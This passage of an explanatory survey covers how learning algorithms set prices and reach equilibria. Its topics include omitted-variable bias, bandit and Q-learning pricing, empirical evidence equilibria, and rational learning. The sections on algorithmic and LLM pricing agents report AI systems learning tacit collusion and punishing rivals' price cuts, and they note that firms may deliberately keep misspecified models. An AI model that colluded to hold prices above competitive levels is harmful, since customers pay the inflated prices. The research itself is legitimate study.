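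The bias disappears and prices converge to the Nash equilibrium if sellers test prices independently or if each one includes every rival's price in its regression. The proof assumes that a seller's own price affects its demand strongly enough relative to its rivals' prices. If sellers track only some of their rivals, prices can instead fall below the Nash level. For example, several small sellers might track one large seller but not one another. If their tests have a correlation of 0.6 with the large seller's and 0.2 with one another's, then two small sellers' tests are negatively related after controlling for the large seller's price, with a coefficient of −0.25. Light and Wang show that such negative coefficients can lower prices in this way.

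### Which price the firms reach

Alan Kirman's 1975 model was also a duopoly in which neither firm realised that its demand depended on the other's price. Each firm updated its estimates of a misspecified demand curve, which could lead to something other than the true situation. Kirman later remarked that, in a sense, the model learns from the agents.

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2015), in *Learning and Pricing with Models That Do Not Explicitly Incorporate Competition*, studied the question in revenue management, the practice of setting prices for things like airline seats. Practitioners often use models with a single seller, and some had conjectured that these models account for competition indirectly because the sales data already reflect it. This conjecture is correct in the duopoly with uncorrelated tests.

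The outcome depends on what the firms already know about demand. If each duopolist knows that the slope is −2 and estimates only the intercept, it makes the correct best response, so prices converge to the Nash price of 4. If each instead knows that the intercept is 12 and estimates only the slope, prices rise to the monopoly price of 6, because when both charge *p*, each sells 12 − *p* and concludes that the slope is −1. Knowing more about demand therefore does not always bring a firm closer to the Nash price.

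If the firms estimate both the intercept and the slope of demand, prices can settle at almost any level, depending on the first few periods. For example, say firm 1 charges 5.8, 4.8 and 3.8 in the first three periods, while firm 2 charges 5.8, 3.8 and 4.8. Firm 1 sells 6.2, 6.2 and 9.2 units, and the line that fits best is 14.4 − 1.5*p*. Firm 2 finds the same line. Both therefore charge 4.8 in the fourth period. Each sells 7.2 units, exactly as the line predicts, so they never change their prices again. Cooper and colleagues used three-period histories to show that prices below, at and above the Nash level can all last.

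These histories don't show which prices firms would reach from an ordinary start. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study firms that begin by independently testing random prices. Each firm then stops testing, and in every period it fits a line to its whole history and charges the price that is best according to that line. Their numerical example is the duopoly above with all prices divided by six, so the results below are converted to the duopoly's units.

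Suppose the tests are small, both firms test around the same average price, and the process runs for a long time. If the average is between 4 and 6, the firms stay there. If it is below 4, they end up at 6, the monopoly price.

This happens because the firms' price adjustments are correlated, while their tests were not. Firms that start around 3 get roughly correct estimates at first, and both raise their prices towards 3.75. Each firm's higher prices now coincide with its rival's, so demand looks less sensitive to price than it is, and both raise their prices again. Firms that start around 5 should both cut their prices, but their tests were so small that even a slight joint cut outweighs the tests in their data and makes further cuts look unprofitable.

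Random variation in demand makes the outcome less certain. Baek and colleagues ran 2,500 simulations in which both firms tested prices around 3.96, just below the Nash price. About a quarter of the runs stayed near the Nash price, and the rest moved close to 6. Larger tests brought prices nearer to the Nash level because they gave each firm more data unrelated to its rival.

The firms don't have to start at the same price. Baek and colleagues prove that prices end up above the Nash level if each firm's average test price is above its best response to the other's average, or if both are below. Averages of 4.5 and 5 qualify, for example, since the best responses to them are 4.125 and 4.25. In a duopoly, at least a quarter of all possible pairs qualify, and simulations show that some of the others lead to high prices too. Baek and colleagues also simulated landlords in Greater Boston, using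 existing estimates of demand for rental housing. Rents quickly rose above the Nash benchmark for a wide range of initial tests.

Light and Wang found that independent price tests lead to the Nash price, but the sellers in their model never stop testing and use only the latest batch of data. Usual prices stay fixed within a batch, so the sellers' joint adjustments between batches don't affect the estimates. A firm could avoid much of the bias if it kept randomising its prices and used only the random changes to estimate the slope of its demand.

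### Traders that estimate their own influence

Simulations from the 1990s show that a trader that estimates its own effect on the price can do worse than a price-taker. Wellman and Hu (1998), in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning*, placed a trader of this kind in a market where agents exchange goods.

Wellman and Hu defined a conjectural equilibrium as a situation in which every agent's expectations come true and each agent responds optimally to its own expectations. As in Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium, expectations about actions not taken can be wrong. Their market was in a conjectural equilibrium when all the agents behaved competitively. With the more sophisticated trader, the market still reliably reached a conjectural equilibrium, but which one it reached depended heavily on that trader's initial belief.

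An initial belief can confirm itself. Suppose a trader sells *x* units at a cost of *x*²/2, and the market price is 10 − 0.5*x*. The trader believes that each extra unit lowers the price by β and adjusts the rest of its forecast until the forecast matches the price it sees. It then sells 10/(1.5 + β) units.

| Belief about the effect of one more unit | Units sold | Price, expected and actual | Profit |
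|---|---|---|---|
| None (price-taker) | 6.67 | 6.67 | 22.2 |
| −0.5 (correct) | 5 | 7.5 | 25 |
| −2 | 2.86 | 8.57 | 20.4 |

In the last row, the trader sells little because it fears driving the price down. As long as it keeps selling the same amount, its price forecast is right every time, but it earns less than the price-taker. A trader that overestimates its effect on the price earns more than the price-taker only if its estimate is below 1.5, three times the true effect. Wellman and Hu similarly found that their trader's actions tended to fulfil its expectations, and that it could end up better or worse off than if it had not tried to model the others.

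### Algorithms that test prices

Pricing software doesn't need to fit a demand curve. A bandit algorithm, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", treats each price as a separate option and learns how much it earns. One well-known version, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", always chooses the price with the highest value of

$$\text{average past profit}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

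where *t* is the current period and *n* is how often it has charged that price. The second part is larger for prices it has rarely tried, so it keeps returning to them. For a monopolist facing stable demand, the rule eventually finds the best price.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, simulated two sellers that each set prices with a refined version of the UCB algorithm and didn't see the other's price. Each seller could choose any of 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00. The Nash price was 0.40 and the joint-monopoly price was 0.80. The researchers varied the random noise in profits, ran each setting 500 times for two million periods, and examined the last 1,000 periods.

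| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Runs in which the two prices ended within one cent | Share of achievable profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 (very noisy) | 0.47 | 3% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% | 89% |
| 10 (little noise) | 0.75 | 69% | 81% |

With a lot of noise, prices were statistically indistinguishable from the Nash price. With little noise, the two algorithms ended up testing the same prices at the same time, and prices approached the monopoly level. The last column compares each seller's profit with the most it could have earned given its rival's behavior, and it shows that less noise led the sellers further from their best responses.

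Two other simulations support correlation as the explanation. In the first, each seller chose a random price 1 per cent of the time and otherwise charged the price with the highest average profit. Prices stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. In the second, one seller used UCB and its rival copied its price, so their prices were perfectly correlated. Prices were nearly the same as when a monopolist used UCB for both products.

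Hansen and colleagues also prove a result for two prices and no noise. The duopoly with prices of 4 and 6 is an example. Each firm earns 32 if both charge 4, and 36 if both charge 6. If they charge different prices, the one charging 4 earns 40 and the other earns 24. A firm therefore earns more by charging 4, whatever its rival charges.

UCB tries each price once in the first two periods. If the firms test the prices in the same order, both record a profit of 36 for the high price and 32 for the low one. If they test them in opposite orders, both record 24 for the high price and 40 for the low one. Either way, the firms have identical records and follow the same rule, so they choose the same price in every later period. They never again see what happens when only one of them charges the low price. They learn that the high price earns more, 36 compared with 32, and the share of periods in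 which they charge the low price shrinks to zero.

This is a special case, and different starting dates or rules could break the pattern. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) proves that "mean-based" bandit algorithms converge to the Nash equilibrium when firms compete on price. These algorithms rarely choose a price whose average past profit is clearly lower than another's. They too use only their own firm's profits, so leaving out the rival doesn't produce high prices unless the firms' price tests also become correlated.

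Some patterns in real prices fit this mechanism but don't prove it. Hansen and colleagues examined price records from 2014 and 2015 for 830 products on Amazon. The correlation between the top two sellers' prices was often close to 0 or close to 1, as in the simulations. Products with the steadiest demand, measured by the flow of new reviews, had higher correlations and higher prices relative to other sellers. But they couldn't observe the sellers' costs or algorithms. Pairs of sellers that an earlier study had identified as using algorithms that react to competitors had a median correlation of only 0.14, compared with 0.54 for pairs with no such seller.

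### Algorithms that remember prices

An algorithm that sees its rival's past prices can retaliate against a price cut, which Hansen's sellers could not do. Suppose both duopolists charge 6, and one considers undercutting. Its most profitable price would be 4.5, which would earn it 40.5 instead of 36 in that period. But if the rival then charged 4 forever, the firm that undercut could earn no more than 32 a period afterwards. This threat prevents undercutting if the firm values a unit of profit in the next period at 53 per cent or more of a unit now. Economists call this tacit collusion because the firms keep prices high without an agreement.

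In 2020, Emilio Calvano and his co-authors published the best-known evidence that software can learn to collude. Their programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. The situation included past prices, so a program could respond to a rival's price cut. Although nobody had programmed them to collude, the programs reached prices above the Nash level and sustained them by rewarding high prices and punishing deviations.

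Q-learners can also charge high prices when retaliation is impossible. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes simulated programs that sold identical products and gave no weight to future profits, so a threat of later punishment could not affect them. Each unit cost 2 to supply, the Nash price was just above 2, and the monopoly price was 10. When the programs updated their estimates for every price each period, including prices they hadn't charged, they quickly converged to the Nash price. When they updated only the estimate for the price they had charged, their prices settled well above cost.

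The programs in these two versions had the same aims and faced the same market, so the learning rule alone explains the difference. The result is also an example of missing evidence, since a program that updates only its estimate for the price it charges can keep a low estimate for a price it rarely tries. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza found a related effect they called "spontaneous coupling", where the estimates of independent learners become linked when they learn slowly and explore little. The link can disappear under a different learning rate.

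The practical importance of the Q-learning results is uncertain. Baek and colleagues point out that Calvano's result depends on a careful choice of the programs' memory, discount factor and exploration rate. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. More firms probably fit a simple demand curve to their own sales, so the omission of rivals' prices is at least as relevant as learned retaliation.

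Both mechanisms may occur in financial markets. Dou and colleagues (2025) simulated speculators that used reinforcement learning to trade on private information. The speculators learned to trade cautiously and earned more than they would have under competition. When there was little random trading and most other investors were insensitive to information, they used price-trigger strategies, in which a suspicious price movement sets off a punishment. In other conditions, the high profits came from a learning bias that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning, which leads the speculators to discard some strategies too readily.

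*The Invisible Handshake* (2025) finds high prices with even simpler learners. It studies a repeated game between a market maker, who controls how easily others can trade, and a trader, who chooses how much to buy or sell. If both adjust their behaviour step by step to increase their own wealth, the price settles above what economic fundamentals justify. This result favours simple adjustment over learned retaliation as an explanation for high prices, but it doesn't depend on either agent fitting a wrong demand curve.

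### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices from written instructions, whereas a Q-learner first needs a long period of costly trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) gives this as the main motivation for an experiment by Sara Fish and her co-authors, who claim to be the first to study collusion among pricing agents based on language models. Their agents, which used OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, quickly reached prices above the Nash level. Their analysis suggested that the agents refrained from cutting prices partly to avoid a price war.

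These agents could see the rival's past prices, so a regression that omits those prices cannot explain the result. The concern about price wars in their written reasoning fits the strategic explanation better. But that reasoning may not determine the price a model sets, and a model could have picked up the idea that price wars are harmful from business texts without working out how this rival would react.

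*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) starts from the strategic explanation. It models pricing agents that may differ, whereas earlier studies mostly paired identical ones, and runs a repeated pricing game with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Under the strategic explanation, differences in patience matter because both firms must be patient enough to keep prices high. In the duopoly, a firm that weights next period's profit at less than 0.53 would undercut the other. If high prices come from a misjudged demand curve, patience makes no difference, because each firm already thinks it is charging the best price for today. Differences in when the firms test prices would matter instead.

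Instructions can also change agents' behaviour. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) pairs two agents based on GPT-4o and gives them either a collusive or a competitive prompt, with three runs of 300 rounds. This design can show whether the prompt affects prices, but high prices under a collusive prompt would be weak evidence of what agents learn by themselves. To test whether agents misjudge demand, an experimenter would have to hide the rival's prices and vary the correlation between the agents' price tests, as Hansen and colleagues did with bandit algorithms.

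### Strategy or failed learning?

Customers pay the same high price whether the sellers punish price cuts or misjudge demand, so some researchers use "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the Nash level. Others want to reserve the term for prices that the firms' behaviour jointly sustains. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* cites Jason Hartline's 2026 argument that some high prices are better understood as each firm independently failing to compete.

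The distinction matters for regulation because a remedy for one cause can make the other worse. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reports that Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay recommend prohibiting algorithms from basing their prices on competitors' prices. This would stop algorithms from punishing price cuts. But if the rule also kept rivals' prices out of the software that estimates demand, it would create the omitted-variable bias that Light and Wang describe. Light and Wang's sellers reach the Nash price when they see every rival's price.

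Simulations can separate the two explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Change | If the threat of punishment keeps prices high | If misjudged demand keeps prices high |
|---|---|---|
| Force one firm to undercut the other briefly | The rival cuts its price, and prices later recover | The rival hardly reacts |
| Give future profits no weight | Prices fall to the Nash level | Prices stay high |
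| Give firms accurate estimates of demand | Prices can stay high | Prices fall to the Nash level |

Calvano's programs showed the retaliation in the first row. Asker's programs gave no weight to the future and still charged high prices, so the threat of retaliation can't explain those prices. Hansen's sellers fit the last column too, since random price tests brought their prices back to about 0.41. One explanation is therefore unlikely to cover every algorithm.

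Checking whether a firm could have earned more at a different price does not show whether it is colluding or mistaken. In either case, a duopolist that charges 6 could gain 4.5 in the current period by undercutting its rival. A colluding firm forgoes that gain because retaliation would make undercutting unprofitable in the long run, whereas a mistaken firm has no strategic reason to forgo it.

Firms that don't retaliate aren't necessarily mistaken, either. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues treat the choice of a pricing algorithm as a game in itself, and find pairs of strategies that produce near-monopoly prices without threats. The pairs are Nash equilibria, so neither firm could gain by switching to another algorithm. A forced price cut would therefore not be enough to show that these firms have chosen well. One would also have to calculate what each could earn with a different algorithm.

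A firm may prefer to keep a bad model even when it understands the model's effects. Suppose the duopolists run perfectly correlated price tests, charge 6 and earn 36 each. If one starts to randomise its tests independently, both firms' estimates become accurate. Both prices then fall to 4, and each firm earns 32. Hansen and colleagues note that firms may jointly have an incentive to be "willfully misspecified". An outsider who saw only the prices and sales could not tell such a firm from one that had made an honest mistake.

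## Agents that predict their surroundings from short memory

The pricing software in the last section fitted a line to its sales and ignored their order. An agent can also use that order to predict its next observation from recent ones. Nicolas Dudebout and Jeff Shamma proposed an equilibrium for such agents in *Empirical evidence equilibria in stochastic games* (2012). In an empirical evidence equilibrium (EEE), each agent best-responds to a simple predictive model whose probabilities match the long-run frequencies of the signals the agent observes.

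The setting is a stochastic game, in which the agents' actions jointly move a shared environment from one state to the next. To play a Nash equilibrium, an agent would have to track the probability of every hidden state and of everything the other agents might have seen. This is often too much to compute, and the agent may not know the environment's rules. An EEE also allows some agents to be more sophisticated than others.

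### True and assumed dynamics

Let *w* be the hidden state of the environment and *a* the actions of all the agents. Agent *i* has a state $x_i$ of its own, such as the charge of a battery, and sees a signal $s_i$, such as a price. A plus sign marks the next period. The true dynamics are

$$w^+\sim\Phi(w,a),\qquad s_i\sim M_i(w),\qquad x_i^+\sim\varphi_i(x_i,s_i,a_i).$$

The agent knows only the last of these rules. In place of the other two it keeps a memory $z_i$, for example the last signal, and a model $\mu_i$ that predicts the next signal from this memory and its own state. It assumes that

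$$s_i\sim\mu_i(z_i,x_i)\quad\text{and}\quad z_i^+=l_i(z_i,s_i),$$

where $l_i$ is the rule for updating its memory. The rule for its own state stays the same. The agent therefore understands how its action changes its own state, but leaves out how the action changes the environment and, through it, later signals.

Let $g_i$ be the agent's payoff in one period and $\delta_i$ the weight it gives to the next period relative to the current one. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted payoff that the agent expects if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards:

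$$Q_i(z_i,x_i,a_i)=\mathbb E_{\mu_i,\varphi_i}\Big[g_i(x_i,a_i,s_i)+\delta_i\max_{a'}Q_i(z_i^+,x_i^+,a')\Big].$$

Strategies σ and models μ form an EEE if two conditions hold for every agent. The first is optimality: in every situation $(z_i,x_i)$, the agent takes an action with the highest Q-value. The second is consistency:

$$\mu_i(z_i,x_i)[s]=\lim_{h\to\infty}P_\sigma\big(s_i^h=s\;\big|\;z_i^h=z_i,\;x_i^h=x_i\big).$$

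The right-hand side is the true long-run frequency of signal *s* in period *h*, among periods in which the agent's memory and state are the same. The model only has to match these frequencies, so the agent's memory determines how strict this requirement is.

### A pattern that one price cannot reveal

Suppose two workshops on an island each decide every hour whether to run a machine. An hour of running is worth 6, and the electricity costs 2 if the price is low and 8 if it is high. The workshops learn the price only after deciding. The probability of a high price is 0.8 if the price was low two hours earlier and 0 if it was high. Each machine that ran in the previous hour adds 0.05 to this probability.

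Suppose first that each workshop remembers only the last price, and that both always run their machines. The price then reverses after two hours with probability 0.9. But a high price follows half of all low prices and half of all high prices, so to each workshop the next price looks like a fair coin toss. It expects to pay 5 for something worth 6, so it always runs the machine. This is an EEE, and every frequency that the workshops test is exactly right.

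A workshop that remembered two prices would notice the reversals, because three low prices in a row occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent if the price were a coin toss. It would also act differently. It would expect to pay 7.4 if the price two hours ago was low and 2.6 if it was high, so it should run the machine only when that earlier price was high.

| What the workshops remember | When they run their machines | Average gain per hour |
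|---|---|---|
| One price each | Always | 1.00 each |
| A remembers two prices, B one | A when the price was high two hours ago, B always | A: 1.73, B: 1.09 |
| Two prices each | When the price was high two hours ago | 1.76 each |

All three rows are EEEs for the memories they describe. The first row is far from a Nash equilibrium, because either workshop could gain 73 per cent more by changing its strategy.

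Longer memory for everyone also creates a new pattern. In the last row, the machines run only after certain prices, and running them affects the next price, so the price now also depends on the price three hours ago. When the price two hours ago was low, the probability of a high price now is 0.9 if the price three hours ago was high, and 0.8 if it was low. A workshop that remembered three prices would detect this dependence but make the same decisions, because electricity is too expensive in both cases. Leaving the dependence out of the model is therefore harmless here, since an error in the model matters only if correcting it would change the best action.

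In the slides *Empirical-evidence Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, Dudebout measures how demanding the test is by its depth. Two processes are depth-*k* consistent if every string of *k* + 1 signals is equally frequent in both. At depth 0, only the overall share of high prices has to match. At depth 1, the frequency of every pair must match too. In the first row of the table, a coin toss passes at depth 1 but fails at depth 2. Buyers in an SEBEU also ignore their own influence, but they must know the distribution of the whole price sequence, as if their memory had no limit.

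A longer memory requires more data, however. With two possible prices, a ten-price memory can hold 1,024 different sequences. If they were equally likely, each would come up once every 43 days on average, so the workshop would need years of hourly prices to estimate what follows each one.

Dudebout proves that for any choice of depths, one for each agent, and any ε > 0, there is an ε-EEE. Here ε is the most an agent could gain according to its own model, whereas the ε in an ε-Nash equilibrium measures real gains. The proof maps strategies to the models consistent with them, and then maps those models to nearly optimal strategies. The combined map is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it maps some strategies to themselves. Dudebout also compares EEE with mean-field equilibrium, which corresponds to a depth-0 model for identical agents and needs a large population to approximate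 a Nash equilibrium.

### How agents that ignore one another become correlated

In some games, the signals are the other players' moves. *Exogenous empirical-evidence equilibria in perfect-monitoring repeated games yield correlated equilibria* (Dudebout and Shamma, 2014) studies players who repeat the same game and see everything the others do. An empirical-evidence equilibrium (EEE) is exogenous if the agents' models treat the signals as independent of their own actions.

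Correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, lets players base their choices on a shared random device, as drivers do at a traffic light. Let π(*a*) be the probability of each combination of actions. It is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player *i*, every action $a_i$ that the device might recommend and every alternative $a_i'$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi(a_i,a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\big]\ge 0.$$

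In a correlated equilibrium, a player who hears a recommendation, and knows what it implies about the others' recommendations, has no reason to disobey it. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' choices are independent.

Dudebout and Shamma illustrate their result with the hawk-dove game, in which two players compete for a prize and each can fight (hawk) or give way (dove). The payoffs here are illustrative.

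| | Hawk | Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |
| **Dove** | 1, 5 | 4, 4 |

The Nash equilibria are hawk against dove, dove against hawk, and one in which both players toss a coin and get 2.5 on average. Suppose a device picks one of the three combinations other than two hawks, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each player their part. A player told to be a hawk knows that the other is a dove, so playing hawk earns 5 and playing dove would earn 4. A player told to be a dove faces a hawk half the time and expects 2.5 from either action, so they gain nothing by disobeying. Each player gets 3.33 on average, and their total of 6.67 is higher than in any Nash equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, found that subjects given private recommendations in this kind of game behaved differently both from subjects without them and from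 the Nash equilibrium in which players randomise.

Players with short memories need no correlating device because they can use the history of play instead. Suppose both remember the last round. If one played hawk and the other dove, they swap roles. If they made the same choice, each tosses a coin to choose its next move. They soon start taking turns. Each can then predict the other's next move perfectly and best-responds to it, so this is an exogenous EEE. In the long run, each plays hawk against dove in half of the rounds and dove against hawk in the other half, which is a correlated equilibrium worth 3 to each player. Each is wrong only in thinking that the other would keep alternating whatever happened, because if one played hawk out of turn, the other would respond with a coin toss.

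An agent that thinks it cannot influence future signals has no reason to give up payoff today, so after each memory it plays a best response to its prediction of the others' next moves. By consistency, that prediction is the true frequency of those moves after that memory. Averaging over all the memories that lead the agent to choose $a_i$ gives the inequality above. Dudebout and Shamma prove that every exogenous EEE of such a repeated game produces a correlated equilibrium of the game played once, and they derive a method for building particular correlated equilibria this way.

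The theorem also limits what these agents can do. In the last section's duopoly with prices of 4 and 6, a firm earned more in the current period by charging 4, whatever its rival did. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore for both firms to charge 4. Even if firms in an exogenous EEE could see every past price, they could not keep prices at 6, because each firm would have to expect retaliation if it undercut the other. Calvano's programs could learn to expect retaliation because their estimates linked a price cut today to the rival's prices tomorrow.

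### Learning under weak coupling

Dudebout's slides include a simulation of two traders who buy and sell one asset. One starts out certain that the price will always be high, and the other that it will always be low. In each round, both traders work out the best strategy for their own forecast, see how often the price is high when both follow their strategies, and move their forecasts part of the way towards that frequency.

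Hamed, Marden and Shamma (2026), in *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling*, prove that a related process converges under certain conditions. They can't expect it to converge in every game, because in a finite game played once, an EEE is the same as a Nash equilibrium (they cite Hamed, 2025, *Distributed learning in games under bounded rationality*), and no known process of this kind reaches Nash equilibrium in all such games. They therefore study environments that depend mostly on outside forces, such as fish stocks that vary with natural conditions as well as the catch.

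Their process, Q-value iteration, repeats three steps:

1. Each agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value in each situation.
2. Each agent sets its model to the exact long-run signal frequencies that these choices produce.
3. Each agent uses the new model to recalculate its Q-values once, with the old Q-values standing in for future payoffs.

Suppose both workshops have a one-price memory, a discount factor of 0.7, and starting Q-values of 0 for running the machine and 1 for leaving it off. They leave their machines off, and the price is high in 44 per cent of hours. At those prices, running would gain 1.33 an hour, so its Q-value rises to 1.33 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.03, while the Q-value of leaving the machine off falls to 0.7. Both now run their machines, which raises the share of high prices to 50 per cent and lowers the gain to 1. Running is still better, so they keep running them. The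 Q-value of running rises to 2.42 and approaches 3.33, with each round closing 30 per cent of the remaining gap.

The workshops' decisions changed the price frequencies only a little, from 44 to 50 per cent, which was too little to change the best action. Hamed and colleagues measure the agents' influence by comparing the true dynamics with a baseline, $\Phi_U$ and $\varphi_{U,i}$, in which actions have no effect. The coupling value is

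$$\lambda=\varepsilon_\Phi+|\mathcal I|\,\varepsilon_\varphi,$$

where $|\mathcal I|$ is the number of agents. To find $\varepsilon_\Phi$, one adds up the absolute differences between the true and baseline probabilities of the next environment state, and takes the largest total over all current states and actions. The same calculation for the agents' own states gives $\varepsilon_\varphi$. For the workshops, the baseline can be the dynamics with one machine running. A second machine raises the probability of a high price by 0.05 and lowers that of a low price by 0.05, so λ is 0.1.

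The main theorem assumes that an EEE exists and has a strict margin, meaning that in every situation the best action's Q-value exceeds the next best by at least some $\xi_i>0$. It also assumes that small changes in the dynamics have limited effects on long-run frequencies, and that no situation becomes vanishingly rare. Under these assumptions, Q-value iteration converges to this equilibrium if λ is small enough.

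The proof follows the effect of a change in strategies. When coupling is weak, the change barely affects the environment, so the signal frequencies and the agents' models hardly move. If agent *i*'s predicted probabilities are never off by more than *e*, its Q-values are eventually off by at most

$$\frac{e\,|\mathcal S_i|\,G_i}{(1-\delta_i)^2},$$

where $|\mathcal S_i|$ is the number of signals and $G_i$ bounds the size of its payoffs. For small enough λ this is less than half the margin, so the equilibrium action has the highest Q-value. From then on every agent plays its equilibrium strategy, the models are exactly right, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\delta_i$. For the workshops, the margin is 1.

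A second theorem replaces the best action with a softmax policy, the rule that Zhu and Han used to smooth an agent's choices. Probabilities are proportional to exp(*Q*/τ), where τ is called the temperature. If the agents share the same discount factor and temperature, each round multiplies the distance between any two sets of Q-values by at most

$$\rho=\delta+\frac{C\lambda}{\tau},$$

where *C* collects the constants of the game. If ρ is below 1, the process converges to a unique point from any start, so there is no need to assume a margin or even that an equilibrium exists. But this point is only an approximate EEE, because the agents sometimes choose worse actions. A lower temperature brings them closer to optimal behaviour and requires weaker coupling.

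### A two-agent example on a knife edge

Hamed and colleagues test the process on a game whose environment has four states. Each of two agents sees one of two signals, remembers the last one, and has two states of its own. The discount factor is 0.7. The environment's transition probabilities are a weighted average,

$$\Phi(a)=\alpha\,\Phi_C(a)+(1-\alpha)\,\Phi_U,$$

of a part that depends on the agents' actions and a part that doesn't. The agents' own states follow a similar mixture. With a coupling weight α of 0.9, the process converges with both the greedy and the softmax policy. With α = 1, agent 2's strategy cycles under both.

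The payoffs explain why. Agent 1 has an action that pays more after either signal, so it never has a reason to change. Agent 2's signals can be labelled good and bad, and its actions bold and cautious. The bold action pays 31 if the next signal is good and −100 if it is bad, while the cautious action pays −21 and −37 respectively. The bold action is therefore better if the probability of a good signal is above 63/115, or about 0.5478. In the equilibrium at α = 0.9, agent 2 is always bold, and its model puts the probability of a good signal at 0.64 after a good one and 0.55 after a bad one, the latter barely above the threshold. The published transition probabilities give the following values.

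| Coupling weight α | What agent 2 does after a bad signal | How often a good signal follows | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Bold | 54.81% | Bold |
| 1 | Bold | 53.1% | Cautious |
| 1 | Cautious | 57.9% | Bold |

At α = 1, taking either action produces evidence that the other is better, as with the seller who could charge 2 or 10. Agent 2 could settle down by randomising after a bad signal until both actions looked equally good, but the greedy rule picks one action at a time.

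The theorem does not account for the convergence at α = 0.9. Measured against the example's baseline, λ is about 2.8, compared with 0.1 for the workshops. Agent 2's margin is about 0.04, so the bound on Q-values would guarantee the right action only if the agent's predictions were accurate to within about 0.00001. Hamed and colleagues report that the process often converges well outside the range where they can prove that it does. It is still an open question how the process behaves as the agents' actions come to dominate the environment.

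An EEE can also be far from a Nash equilibrium when coupling is weak. The workshops have little influence on the price, but they still lose a lot by forgetting what it was two hours ago. They would lose about as much if their machines had no effect on the price at all.

The iteration is least realistic in its second step, which gives every agent exact long-run frequencies. Real agents would have to estimate these from data, keeping their strategies fixed while they collected it and then all changing strategies at the same time. In the example at α = 0.9, agent 2 would need about ten million observations following a bad signal to distinguish 54.81 from 54.78 per cent at two standard errors. Q-learners, such as Calvano's pricing programs, instead update their estimates after individual observations, while the other agents are still changing.

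## Agents that predict everyone, themselves included

The workshops in the last section lost money because they remembered too little. Agents with unlimited memory and computing power might do better, and *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which they would. Its players repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and see every move. Each starts with a belief about the strategies the others will follow for the whole game, updates it by Bayes' rule, and chooses the best response to it, taking future rounds into account. A strategy can include any way of reacting or learning, so the players needn't assume that the others' behavior is fixed. If their beliefs are compatible with the strategies they actually use, they come to predict one another accurately, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

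### When players learn to predict one another

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose they repeat this game and a payoff in the next round is worth 90 per cent of the same payoff now. Each player thinks that the other follows either "always defect" or "grim trigger", which cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects forever.

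A player who opens by cooperating can earn a total of 20 against grim trigger and 9 against always defect. Opening with defection earns 12 and 10. If *p* is the probability that the opponent plays grim trigger, opening with cooperation is better when 9 + 11*p* exceeds 10 + 2*p*, which happens when *p* is above 1/9.

A player with a higher *p* follows grim trigger, cooperating for as long as the other does, while a player with a lower *p* always defects. The other player considered either strategy possible. After one round each knows what the other is doing, and play follows a Nash equilibrium from then on. If both start with *p* = 0.2 they cooperate forever, and if both start with *p* = 0.05 they defect forever. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem covers both outcomes but doesn't determine which one occurs.

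Their condition on beliefs is called absolute continuity. Let μ be the true probability distribution over infinite courses of play, and $\xi_i$ the distribution that player *i* expects. For every event *E*,

$$\mu(E)>0 \;\Rightarrow\; \xi_i(E)>0.$$

A player must therefore not rule out anything that can happen, including events that depend on infinitely many rounds. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability 0.5 in every round, while player 1 believes the probability is either 0.4 or 0.6. Player 1 considers every finite record of moves possible, but considers it impossible that player 2 will cooperate in half of all rounds in the long run. Player 2 will certainly do so, and the condition therefore fails.

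The simplest way to satisfy it is to have a grain of truth, meaning a belief that gives the others' true strategies some positive probability, however small. Suppose player 1 gives player 2's true strategy a probability of 1/1,000, and that this strategy doesn't randomise. Whenever player 1 gives player 2's actual move a probability of one half or less, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability of the true strategy. Ten doublings would take it above 1, so this can happen in at most nine rounds, however long the game lasts.

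A player who accurately predicts what happens can still be wrong about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. Kalai and Lehrer prove that, despite such errors, some Nash equilibrium always produces the same course of play here. In the first section, two players could disagree about player 3 forever because player 3 couldn't tell which of them had gone down. In a repeated game where everyone sees every move, everyone knows who deviated, so the others' strategies can respond to each player's deviation exactly as that player expects.

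### Strategies that the opponent has ruled out

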